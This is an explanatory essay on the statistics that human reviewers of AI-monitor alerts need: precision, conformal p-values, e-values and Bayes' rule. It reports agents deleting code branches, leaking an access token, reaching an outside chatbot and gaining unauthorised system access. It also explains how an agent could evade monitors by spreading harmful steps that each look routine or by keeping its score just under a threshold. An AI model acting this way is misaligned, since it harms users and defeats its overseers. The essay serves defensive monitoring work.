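# What Statistics Human Reviewers of AI Alerts Need

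## How does an AI transcript reach a human reviewer?

AI companies record what their systems do and run automated checks on those records for signs of harm. When a check finds something suspicious, a person may read the record and decide what to do. The record often comes with a number, and the reviewer needs to know what that number measures to make a good decision.

A transcript records one piece of work: the instructions an AI system received, the text it produced, and any commands it ran, with their results. A monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that scores transcripts or single actions for signs of harm. If a score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a flag, or alert, which waits in the review queue for a person. A harmful case is a transcript that a fully informed reviewer would say needed intervention.

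Much of the material now comes from AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. People can't read all the transcripts that so many agents produce.

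### Misuse, misbehaviour and the moment of review

Some monitors look for misuse, in which a user seeks to cause harm, for example by asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Others look for misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that the user didn't ask for. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour contains fairly mundane cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes these cases to overeagerness. The more serious worry is an agent that deliberately tampers with safety research or hides a backdoor in code.

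A reviewer looking for misuse and one looking for misbehaviour need to know different things about the same transcript. If an agent scans a network for weak points, the misuse reviewer wants to know who the user is and what they are after, while the misbehaviour reviewer wants to know whether the user asked for the scan. Misuse can also be invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of click farms, where each interaction looks harmless and only the pattern across many is a problem. A monitor that reduces each interaction to one number will tend to miss such patterns. Anthropic therefore runs separate monitors for misuse such as bioweapons development, and does not count on them to catch sabotage by its own models.

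Most of the review discussed here happens after the AI has acted and is usually called offline monitoring. The alternative is to check an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting of the company's coding tool in which a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, checks each command or file change in advance for destructive effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for test environments, where the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out.

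Checking an AI's action before it happens can prevent harm, but every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. If the check happens afterward, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read, if anyone reads it at all, but a true alarm may come after the damage is done.

### One transcript, step by step

Suppose a transcript like the one with the access token passes through the system in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The monitor has to process the transcript before it can score it. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and typed commands. Each run also included the earlier actions in the same piece of work, so the monitor's actual coverage was more than a tenth.

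Coverage had changed by the summer. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report, Anthropic was now using two monitors with very different sampling rates. One covered every output produced with extended reasoning in the common agent tools. The other covered a quarter of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. Nothing an agent does outside the sampled traffic is flagged. Rud.is recounts a case in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

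If the monitor checks the transcript, it assigns a score. Say the scale runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70, and this transcript scores 87, so the monitor flags it. Staff could lower the threshold to 50 to catch more harmful cases, but the queue would be longer, and no threshold avoids this tradeoff.

In February the monitor flagged on the order of 10,000 items a week. A second, cheaper model then threw out the common kinds of false alarm. This filter gets less attention than the monitor but probably deserves more, since a filter that removes false alarms will usually remove some real cases too. Figures for auto mode, which also works in two stages, show how large the loss can be. gu-log (2026), a blog relaying Anthropic's results, reports that the first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly stopped only 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised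 the share of real overeager actions that slipped through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is rough because the test included only 52 such actions, but misses also roughly tripled, from 1.8% to 5.7%, on 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle out data.

The remaining flagged transcripts go to a model that summarises each one and then summarises the summaries. In February, a researcher in AI control, the field concerned with keeping untrusted AI systems in check, read the results along with about 20 full transcripts a week. A reviewer might therefore see the full token transcript, a line about it in a summary, or nothing about it at all.

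A reviewer who reads the transcript can dismiss the flag as a false alarm, which is usually right but sometimes a serious mistake. Anthropic found in 2026 that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long. The reviewer can instead investigate, for example by asking the engineer whether the upload was intended, escalate to a larger team, or stop the run if the agent is still working.

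Stopping a run can be slow, even after a person starts reviewing it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

### Four rates from one table

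Four rates describe how well a monitor performs, and all four come from one small table of counts. The counts here are invented, but the monitor's flag rate, 1.5 transcripts in every thousand, is about the same as that of Anthropic's monitors.

| | Harmful cases | Harmless transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 141 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,849 | 99,850 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

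The base rate is the share of monitored transcripts that are harmful, here 10 out of 100,000, or 0.01%. The detection rate is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, 141 out of 99,990, or about 0.14%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, 9 out of 150, or 6%.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the 141 false alarms, but the false-alarm rate divides by all harmless transcripts and precision divides by all flags. This monitor flags less than 0.2% of harmless transcripts, yet 94% of its flags are false alarms. An engineer tuning the monitor may care mostly about the first figure, but the second describes what a reviewer finds in the queue.

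### How much people read

By the second half of 2026, Anthropic's monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Human reviewers read about 50 of those 100,000.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but if 100,000 flags are one or two per thousand, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, the only one these figures cover. Fifty readings would then cover at most one transcript in a million. For OpenAI, the same authors infer from the company's own reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding transcripts were escalated to human review.

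Since February, flags have risen from about 10,000 a week to about 100,000, while full readings have risen from about 20 to about 50, so the share of flags that a person reads in full has fallen from one in 500 to one in 2,000. Wider coverage probably explains much of the rise in flags, but it doesn't reduce the reviewers' workload.

Human review is less haphazard than "one in 2,000" makes it sound. The 50 transcripts are those left after filtering and summarizing, so they should be much more suspicious than 50 flags chosen at random. How much more depends entirely on how good the filter is.

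Pistillo and colleagues also worry about surges. They calculate that if an incident set off 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 a week would take 100 weeks. This assumes that a person must read every flag, which isn't true even in an ordinary week, and they acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency. The more likely failure is that the filter and the summaries determine which of the 5,000 flags anyone sees.

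One large search gives a hint of how many harmful cases there are to find. After Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic went back through roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about, which is about one per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million that the first scan passed on. These rates cover one serious kind of misbehaviour in one collection of records, and milder trouble, such as deleting a branch, is surely far more common. Still, a reviewer looking for the worst cases should expect to read for a very long time without finding one.

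### What companies publish about how well it works

Real harmful transcripts are scarce, so developers test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of thing a misbehaving agent might do. In Anthropic's February tests, the monitor flagged 91% of 187 transcripts built around subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had supplied, 98% of 46 from another outside group, and all 5 real transcripts that someone had edited by hand to include an attack. Anthropic did not test the filter that comes after the monitor.

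*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an assessment by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), focuses on that omission. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get past the later filters to a human reader. The 91% is therefore an upper limit on the share of those attacks that reach a reader, and the true share could be much lower. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI notes that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything on the subject.

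GovAI wants companies to report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, what fraction of synthetic attacks reaches a person, and how many of those the person then escalates. The last figure tests the reviewer as much as the software. GovAI also asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble what a real misaligned model would do, since the other figures mean little unless the attacks are realistic.

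These requests are sensible, but a company could meet all of them without giving its reviewers the figure they most need, the monitor's precision. Synthetic attacks fill in only the left-hand column of the table. They provide an estimate of the detection rate, but not of how many harmless transcripts the monitor flags or how common harmful cases are in real traffic, and precision depends on all three. The closest the February report comes to giving precision is a statement that neither the monitor nor employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the sabotage the company fears. This is only mildly reassuring, since about 20 full transcripts are read each week.

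### The number beside the flag

A reviewer reading a flagged transcript must decide whether the case is harmful and, if it may be, what to do about it now. The flag might come with several kinds of numbers.

The monitor gave this transcript a raw score of 87 out of 100. Reviewers can use raw scores to rank flags, but an 87 from one monitor may not mean the same as an 87 from another, and it does not mean an 87% chance of harm. A p-value compares the score with those of harmless transcripts. A p-value of 0.001 means that only one in a thousand harmless transcripts would score at least this high.

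A severity grade such as "high risk" describes how bad the matter would be if it were real, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that it is real. In 2026 Anthropic had a model search past conversations by outside contractors for harmful biological content, and the model graded 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Only 62 were unrelated to red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a model's defences, and according to rud.is the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those.

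The last candidate is the probability that the case is harmful, which would be 6% for a typical flag from the monitor in the table. This number is directly relevant to the first thing the reviewer must decide. It is also the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because someone must first find out how similar flags turned out.

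## What does a p-value against harmless behaviour tell a reviewer?

A p-value is much easier to obtain than a probability of harm because it requires only a collection of harmless transcripts, and a company whose agents mostly behave well has millions of those. But a p-value describes how harmless transcripts score, while the reviewer wants to know whether this transcript is harmless.

### Building a p-value from scratch

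Take a monitor that gives every transcript a score, and stop changing it. Then collect n transcripts that people have checked and found harmless, and that nobody used to train the monitor. Statisticians call this collection the calibration set. Score all of them. When a new transcript arrives, score it too, count how many calibration transcripts score at least as high, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is a conformal p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula, in which k is the count:

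$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose the calibration set has 999 transcripts and the new transcript, the one with the access token, scored 87. If four calibration transcripts score 87 or more, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none do, it is 1/1,000, or 0.001. A score of 99 would then also get 0.001, because the calibration set has no scores in that range.

The added one is the new transcript itself, counted as harmless. Without it, any score higher than every calibration score would get a p-value of zero, as if no harmless transcript could ever score that high.

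With n calibration transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes as a possible limitation of the method. With 999 transcripts, the minimum is 0.001. A p-value of one in a million requires at least 999,999 harmless transcripts, so a reviewer who sees one should ask whether that many were used. Some software gets below the minimum by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores, but the p-value then depends on the curve's shape in a region with no data. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer this option in their package, but they warn that it is not conformal and has no guarantee for finite samples.

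### The guarantee and why it holds

If a monitor flags every transcript whose p-value is at or below some level α, it will flag at most a share α of harmless transcripts. The company can therefore cap the false-alarm rate in advance by choosing α. For example, an α of 0.001 caps it at one harmless transcript in a thousand.

The proof assumes only that the transcripts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same stream of traffic are exchangeable.

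If the new transcript is harmless, nothing sets it apart from the 999 calibration transcripts, so it is equally likely to land at any rank when all 1,000 are ranked by score. Its p-value can be 0.001 only if it ranks first, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.005 or less only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 in 1,000. Ties can only raise p-values, which makes false alarms rarer. The same argument works for any α and any n.

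The proof does not depend on how the monitor works. A monitor that scored transcripts at random would still produce valid p-values. It would flag one transcript in a thousand, whether harmless or harmful, so a valid p-value is not evidence that the monitor can detect anything.

The shuffling applies to whole transcripts, not to the steps inside them. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) stress this in *Conf-Guard* for conversations in which an attacker tries to persuade a chatbot to break its safety rules. The attacker may change tactics at every turn, as long as the conversations come from the same source.

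The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a company might have collected, but a company that calibrates once and then uses the result for months relies on just one. With 999 transcripts and α at 0.001, there is about a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.3%, three times the intended cap. An unlucky calibration set would affect every flag, because p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

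More calibration data supports a stronger assurance about the false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a standard formula to calculate the minimum needed. A company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, and at least 2,995 to be equally sure that it is at most 0.1%.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Ordinary use changes often, for example when a company releases a new model or a team takes up security testing, and harmless transcripts then stop resembling the calibration set. Suppose a new kind of harmless work makes up 1% of traffic, and a tenth of it scores above the threshold. The overall false-alarm rate then doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Reviewers can't tell this from the flags, because the p-values still come out at 0.001.

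Gao found a gap of about this size in an experiment with monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its text. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tools. Gao set thresholds that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10%, but on new test cases the rate was 18.7% to 20%. For the monitor at 18.7%, an unlucky calibration set would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases almost certainly differed in kind from the calibration cases.

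Statisticians can sometimes repair this by giving more weight to the calibration transcripts that look most like current traffic. The repair can't work if the calibration set contains nothing like the new traffic. It can also fail without warning, as it did in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), where the weighting step collapsed for three of four classifiers. Collecting a fresh calibration set is safer.

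A fresh set may contain harmful cases that nobody noticed. These usually lower the number of false alarms, but they also make the monitor miss more harmful transcripts. Say five of the 999 calibration transcripts are harmful and score above 90. A new harmful transcript that scores 90 has at least those five above it, so its p-value is at least 0.006, and a monitor with α at 0.001 will miss it. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found across nine datasets that false alarms stayed under the cap and detection suffered. The exception is a monitor that tends to score harmful cases lower than harmless ones, where contamination can push false alarms above the cap.

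This limits how small a valid p-value can get. At the base rate in the earlier table, 0.01%, a random set of 999 transcripts probably contains no harmful ones, but a random set of a million contains about 100. Perhaps 50 of those would score above a typical harmful transcript, so its p-value could not fall below about 0.00005, however rare its score is among truly harmless transcripts. A company that wants p-values of one in a million needs a calibration set too large for people to check.

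Removing all the highest-scoring calibration transcripts discards unusual harmless ones along with the harmful ones, which pushes the false-alarm rate above the cap. Bashari and colleagues propose that people label only the highest-scoring transcripts, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the harmful ones. Reading 50 transcripts would take about a week at the rate Anthropic reported in 2026, which seems a reasonable amount of work.

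The easiest mistake to make with agents is to score each step and treat the highest score as a single test. Gao calculates that if each step of a harmless transcript has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, 40.1% of ten-step transcripts and 64.2% of twenty-step transcripts will cross it at least once. A stricter threshold has the same problem on longer transcripts. At α = 0.001 per step, 18% of harmless 200-step transcripts would still raise a flag.

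The remedy is to take the highest step score from each calibration transcript as well, and compare the new transcript's highest score with those. This restores the cap on false alarms for transcripts as a whole, but long transcripts still have more chances to reach a high score, so they will account for most of the false alarms. A company whose agents work for hours should probably calibrate long and short transcripts separately.

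### Watching an agent step by step

Comparing highest scores works well for a finished transcript, but a monitor that may have to stop an agent in the middle of a task must check after every step, without knowing how many steps remain. Statisticians have developed e-values for this kind of repeated checking. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. The null here is the benign null, the assumption being tested that the transcript comes from ordinary harmless behaviour.

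The usual explanation is a bet. A gambler starts with 1 coin and bets against the null at every step, at odds that are fair if the agent is harmless. Suppose reading a credentials file makes up 2% of harmless agents' steps and 6% of harmful agents' steps. The gambler's money is multiplied by 6/2 = 3 each time the agent reads one, and by 94/98 ≈ 0.96 each time it does something else. If the agent is harmless, the gambler has 1 coin on average, however long the agent works. A 20-step transcript with five such reads would leave the gambler with about 130 coins.

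By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α coins. A monitor that raises a flag at 100 coins will therefore flag at most 1% of harmless transcripts, even if it checks after every step and the agent never stops. This limit depends on the 2% being right, but an error in the 6% only makes the monitor take longer to catch harmful agents. Conveniently, the 2% comes from harmless transcripts, which are plentiful.

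Real monitors have to learn such ratios from data, and the threshold of 1/α then loses its guarantee. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) instead records the highest value the bet reaches in each calibration run and sets the threshold from those values. On one question-answering dataset, with a deliberately loose 40% cap on false alarms, this method raised false alarms on 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failing ones. The raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 60% of successful ones.

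Several 2026 systems use the same mathematics. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) applies the 1/α threshold to a running likelihood ratio to detect AI agents that secretly work together. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies it to automatic control systems, where small, persistent violations add up to strong evidence and the effect of isolated blips fades.

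Monitors of language models may not need all this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with one fixed threshold on the raw score, calibrated on whole transcripts. The fixed threshold performed about as well and raised alarms earlier. One E-valuator version also exceeded its false-alarm cap on one model, at the strict settings of 5% and 10%. The fixed threshold looks like the better place to start for most review queues.

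All these methods control false alarms on the null class, which is often defined by something other than harmlessness. In E-valuator, the null is a run that ends in a correct answer. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also calibrates its alerts on successful runs. An agent that successfully steals a database has completed its task, so an alert about it could count as a false alarm for these monitors. They should, however, flag a harmless agent that gets stuck.

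Zhang and colleagues calibrate Conf-Guard on malicious conversations instead of harmless ones, so the guarantee is that the system will stop at least a chosen share of attacks. They point out that a system could meet this guarantee by ending every conversation before it starts. A reviewer who hears that a monitor has a "95% guarantee" needs to know whether the 95% refers to harmless or malicious transcripts.

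### What a small p-value does not mean

The American Statistical Association (ASA) considers p-values so widely misused that it issued six principles for interpreting them in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The principles, as listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), apply to flagged transcripts almost unchanged.

A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a specified model. For a flag, the model is the calibration set, which comes from particular products in a particular month. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, so 0.001 does not mean a 0.1% chance that the transcript is harmless. In the earlier table, every flag has a p-value of about 0.0014 or less, yet 94% of the flags are harmless. Calculating the probability that a flagged transcript is harmless also requires the base rate and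 the detection rate.

The ASA also warns that a p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. An agent that deletes a branch in a bizarre way may get a smaller p-value than one that quietly weakens a safety test. A p-value by itself also isn't a good measure of evidence, because it doesn't take into account how harmful transcripts score. If one in a thousand transcripts scores 87 or more among both harmless and harmful ones, then reaching 87 is no evidence either way.

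The first of the two remaining principles is that nobody should make a decision only because a p-value passes a threshold. A company can reasonably use a threshold to decide what enters the queue, but not whether to suspend a user's account. The second is to report fully, which for a flag includes reporting how many monitors checked the transcript. If 20 monitors each use an α of 0.001, up to 2% of harmless transcripts will get at least one flag.

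OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows how behaviour can be odd but harmless. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of transcripts over five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. An employee who asks an agent to sneak data past the security team will produce a transcript unlike almost anything in ordinary work. If it scores higher than all 999 calibration transcripts, its p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with a calibration set of that size, even though the employee was only testing the system.

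Harmful behaviour can also look common. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes agents whose actions would each pass a safety check alone but together add up to a violation. An agent might open a customer database to answer a support question, save a summary to a file, and an hour later email the file to an outside address. Each step appears in thousands of harmless transcripts. If the transcript's highest step score is 30, and 400 of the 999 calibration transcripts reach 30, the p-value is 401/1,000, or about 0.4. No reviewer will see a transcript with a p-value that high, so an agent trying to hide would aim for a score like this.

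### What it is good for

A p-value is useful for running a monitor. For example, it puts different monitors on a common scale, which raw scores don't. If two monitors both have sound calibration sets, a score with a p-value of 0.001 on one is as rare among harmless transcripts as a score with the same p-value on the other.

P-values also let a company limit the reviewers' expected workload from false alarms in advance, because the expected number of false alarms is at most α times the number of harmless transcripts. If 100,000 transcripts arrive each week and reviewers have time for 50 false alarms, α should be 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration transcripts. Anthropic's platform has 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the same limit of 50 would require an α between one in a million and one in two million, and a clean calibration set of one to two million transcripts. A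 threshold alone can't realistically reduce false alarms that far, so most of the reduction has to come from filters and summaries.

Such a strict threshold would also miss many positive cases. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 96% of the time, but caught only 64% of the positive cases when its threshold was set to cap false alarms at 5%. Another monitor, which ranked the positive case higher 92% of the time, caught none of 38 positive cases.

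In principle, p-values can limit the share of false alarms in the queue, which is what reviewers care about. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m transcripts from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k transcripts. On average, at most a fraction α of the flags will be false alarms.

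The procedure is difficult to use because it requires very small p-values. To flag ten transcripts out of 100,000 with at most 10% false alarms, the tenth-smallest p-value must be 0.00001 or less, so the calibration set must contain at least 99,999 clean transcripts. If no stricter threshold could separate the nine harmful flags in the earlier table from the 141 harmless ones, the procedure would return an empty queue. It also doesn't protect against false alarms from kinds of harmless work missing from the calibration set, such as a new team's security tests.

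Perhaps the most underrated use of these p-values is detecting drift, a gradual or sudden change in the traffic or the monitor. Nearly all transcripts are harmless, so if the calibration set is still representative, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 1% at or below 0.01. If 3% fall there one week, the traffic or the monitor has changed, because harmful cases at a base rate of 0.01% are too rare to explain the increase.

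The betting method also works on the whole stream of transcripts instead of one agent's steps. In one version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, each p-value multiplies the gambler's money by 0.5/√p. A single p-value of 0.001 multiplies it by about 16, but eight ordinary p-values of 0.5 cancel that gain, so only a sustained run of small ones sets off the alarm. *WATCH* (2025) extends the approach so that it adapts to mild changes in the inputs and helps diagnose harmful ones. Older versions add new transcripts to the reference set as they arrive, so changed behaviour soon looks normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses this by keeping the reference set fixed and adding a penalty for the uncertainty this brings.

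Leong's experiments suggest that drift alarms can be quick. A simple test on the scores detected 87% of artificial changes after about 40 inputs on average. These changes were fairly easy to spot because they mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. On mixed production traffic, the same test raised 5.4 times as many false alarms until Leong recalibrated it, so a drift detector needs a representative reference set as much as the monitor does.

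Leong also describes a failure that a drift check should catch. Some monitors are reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer. When Leong limited three older ones to 16 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), the reasoning used up all the tokens, and none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would keep running without reporting an error, but the p-values would all be identical.

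## How likely is a flagged transcript to be harmful?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged transcript is harmful, based on the monitor's false-alarm rate, its detection rate, and the base rate of harmful transcripts.

### A million transcripts

Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 transcripts and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%.

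The same calculation is often easier in odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a transcript is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of harmless ones, so it is 800 times as likely to flag a harmful transcript as a harmless one. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio of a flag. Multiplying the original odds by 800 gives 800 to 9,999, or about 8 to 100. That is a probability of 8/108, or 7.4%.

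In symbols, H means that the transcript is harmful, H̄ that it is harmless, and F that the monitor flags it:

$$\frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(\bar{H} \mid F)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})} \times \frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(F \mid \bar{H})}$$

The rule follows from counting flagged transcripts. The share of all transcripts that are harmful and flagged is P(H) × P(F | H), and the share that are harmless and flagged is P(H̄) × P(F | H̄). Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flagged transcript is harmful.

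Odds also make it easy to add evidence. Suppose a second model checks the 1,080 flags and keeps 90% of the harmful ones but only 5% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 18, so for the flags it keeps, the odds of harm rise from 80:1,000 to 72:50, a probability of 59%. Both percentages have to come from transcripts that the first monitor has already flagged, because a second model that makes the same mistakes will remove a far smaller share of the harmless transcripts from the queue than from ordinary traffic.

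The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and shows how precision changes with the other two rates.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

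If harmful transcripts become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate must also fall tenfold to keep precision the same. If a company moves a monitor from a product where 1 in 1,000 transcripts is harmful to one where 1 in 100,000 is, precision will drop from 44% to 0.8%, even if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. If the monitor in the example caught all 100 harmful transcripts, precision would rise only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 13.8%.

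### The ceiling at a threshold

A company that flags every transcript with a p-value of at most α can work out the highest precision it could hope for. With base rate π and detection rate d, precision is πd/(πd + (1 − π)α). This is highest when d is 1:

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)\,\alpha}$$

With a base rate of 0.01% and an α of 0.001, the probability that a flagged transcript is harmful is at most 9.1%, even if the monitor catches every harmful transcript. This limit assumes that the monitor flags exactly a share α of harmless transcripts. If it flags fewer, for example because many scores are tied, the probability could be higher.

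Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues express the same limit as odds in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015). Passing a threshold multiplies the odds by d/α, which can't exceed 1/α. At the traditional scientific threshold of 0.05, the odds can rise at most 20-fold, so a hypothesis that starts with odds below 1 to 20 is still more likely false than true after a "significant" result.

Geneticists faced this problem when they searched for links between genes and diseases. Early searches used ordinary significance thresholds, and many of the results did not replicate. In 2007 a large consortium assumed prior odds of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 50%. It wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a link was real before announcing it, which required an α of 0.0000005. The consortium reported 21 links at that threshold, and other researchers have replicated nearly all of them.

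A company could do the same calculation for its monitor. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is harmful and the monitor detects 80% of those, α must be about 0.000008 for the odds that a flagged transcript is harmful to be 10 to 1. That requires a calibration set of about 125,000 clean transcripts. The detection rate would probably fall at such a strict threshold, so the company would need an even smaller α.

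### A flag with an exact p-value

The ceiling applies to all transcripts with p-values of at most 0.001, taken together. A transcript with a p-value of exactly 0.001 is usually less likely to be harmful than the group as a whole.

*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) illustrates the difference with simulated drug trials in which half the drugs don't work. Among all trials with a p-value below 0.05, the share of useless drugs could in principle be as low as 4.8%. Among trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, the share is at least 23%, and typically close to 50%.

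They also give a limit that requires only the p-value. For any p below about 0.37, the evidence can multiply the odds against the null by at most

$$\frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}$$

A p-value of exactly 0.001 can multiply the odds that a transcript is harmful by at most about 53. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the transcript then has at most a 0.5% chance of being harmful. At p = 0.005, the limit is about 14, and the chance is at most 0.14%.

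If the transcript is harmless, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the density of p is 1. If it is harmful, small p-values should be more common, and a simple family of curves with this shape is ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1. Because the harmless density is 1, the likelihood ratio at a given p is the height of the harmful curve. That height is greatest when ξ = 1/ln(1/p), and substituting this value gives the formula. The limit is therefore the likelihood ratio a reviewer would get by choosing, after seeing the p-value, the curve that makes the transcript look most likely to be harmful.

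The bound requires valid p-values, so drift in harmless traffic can break it. The harmful curve doesn't have to belong to that family, but among harmful transcripts with p-values below a given level, the share below half that level must not shrink as the level gets smaller.

A monitor could violate this second condition. If half of all harmful transcripts had p-values between 0.0009 and 0.0011, a p-value in that range would multiply the odds by 2,500. An agent trying to keep its score just below a known threshold might produce a cluster like this. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, checked the bound for several standard tests and found that it usually holds or is only slightly exceeded. The main exception was tests with very small samples, where the true figure could be more than 2.5 times the bound at p = 0.001.

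The bound is most useful for a monitor trained only on harmless transcripts, because nobody can say what scores harmful ones would get. Sellke and colleagues recommend it for cases like this, where there is no explicit alternative to the null hypothesis. A company with a good collection of harmful examples should estimate the likelihood ratio directly, and the estimate will usually be lower than the bound.

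Learning that a transcript's p-value is 0.001 or less can raise the odds that it is harmful by at most 1,000-fold, while learning that it is exactly 0.001 can raise them by at most 53-fold. The first limit is higher because it also covers transcripts with p-values such as 0.0001 or 0.000001, which are much stronger evidence than a p-value of exactly 0.001.

No monitor that meets the second condition can reach both limits. A monitor with perfect detection at a threshold of 0.001 would give nearly all harmful transcripts p-values far below 0.001, leaving almost none at 0.001 itself. A monitor that reaches the 53-fold limit catches only 37% of harmful transcripts at this threshold. The monitor in the running example catches 80%, so the same condition limits the increase to about 26-fold, and a transcript at exactly 0.001 has at most a 0.26% chance of being harmful.

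With a small calibration set, the distinction disappears. If a company has 999 calibration transcripts, a p-value of 0.001 means only that the new transcript outscored them all, by a little or a lot, so the 1,000-fold limit applies. With 99,999 calibration transcripts, the same p-value means that exactly 99 of them scored at least as high, and the 53-fold limit applies. A reviewer needs to know the size of the calibration set to tell these cases apart.

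### One flag on a list

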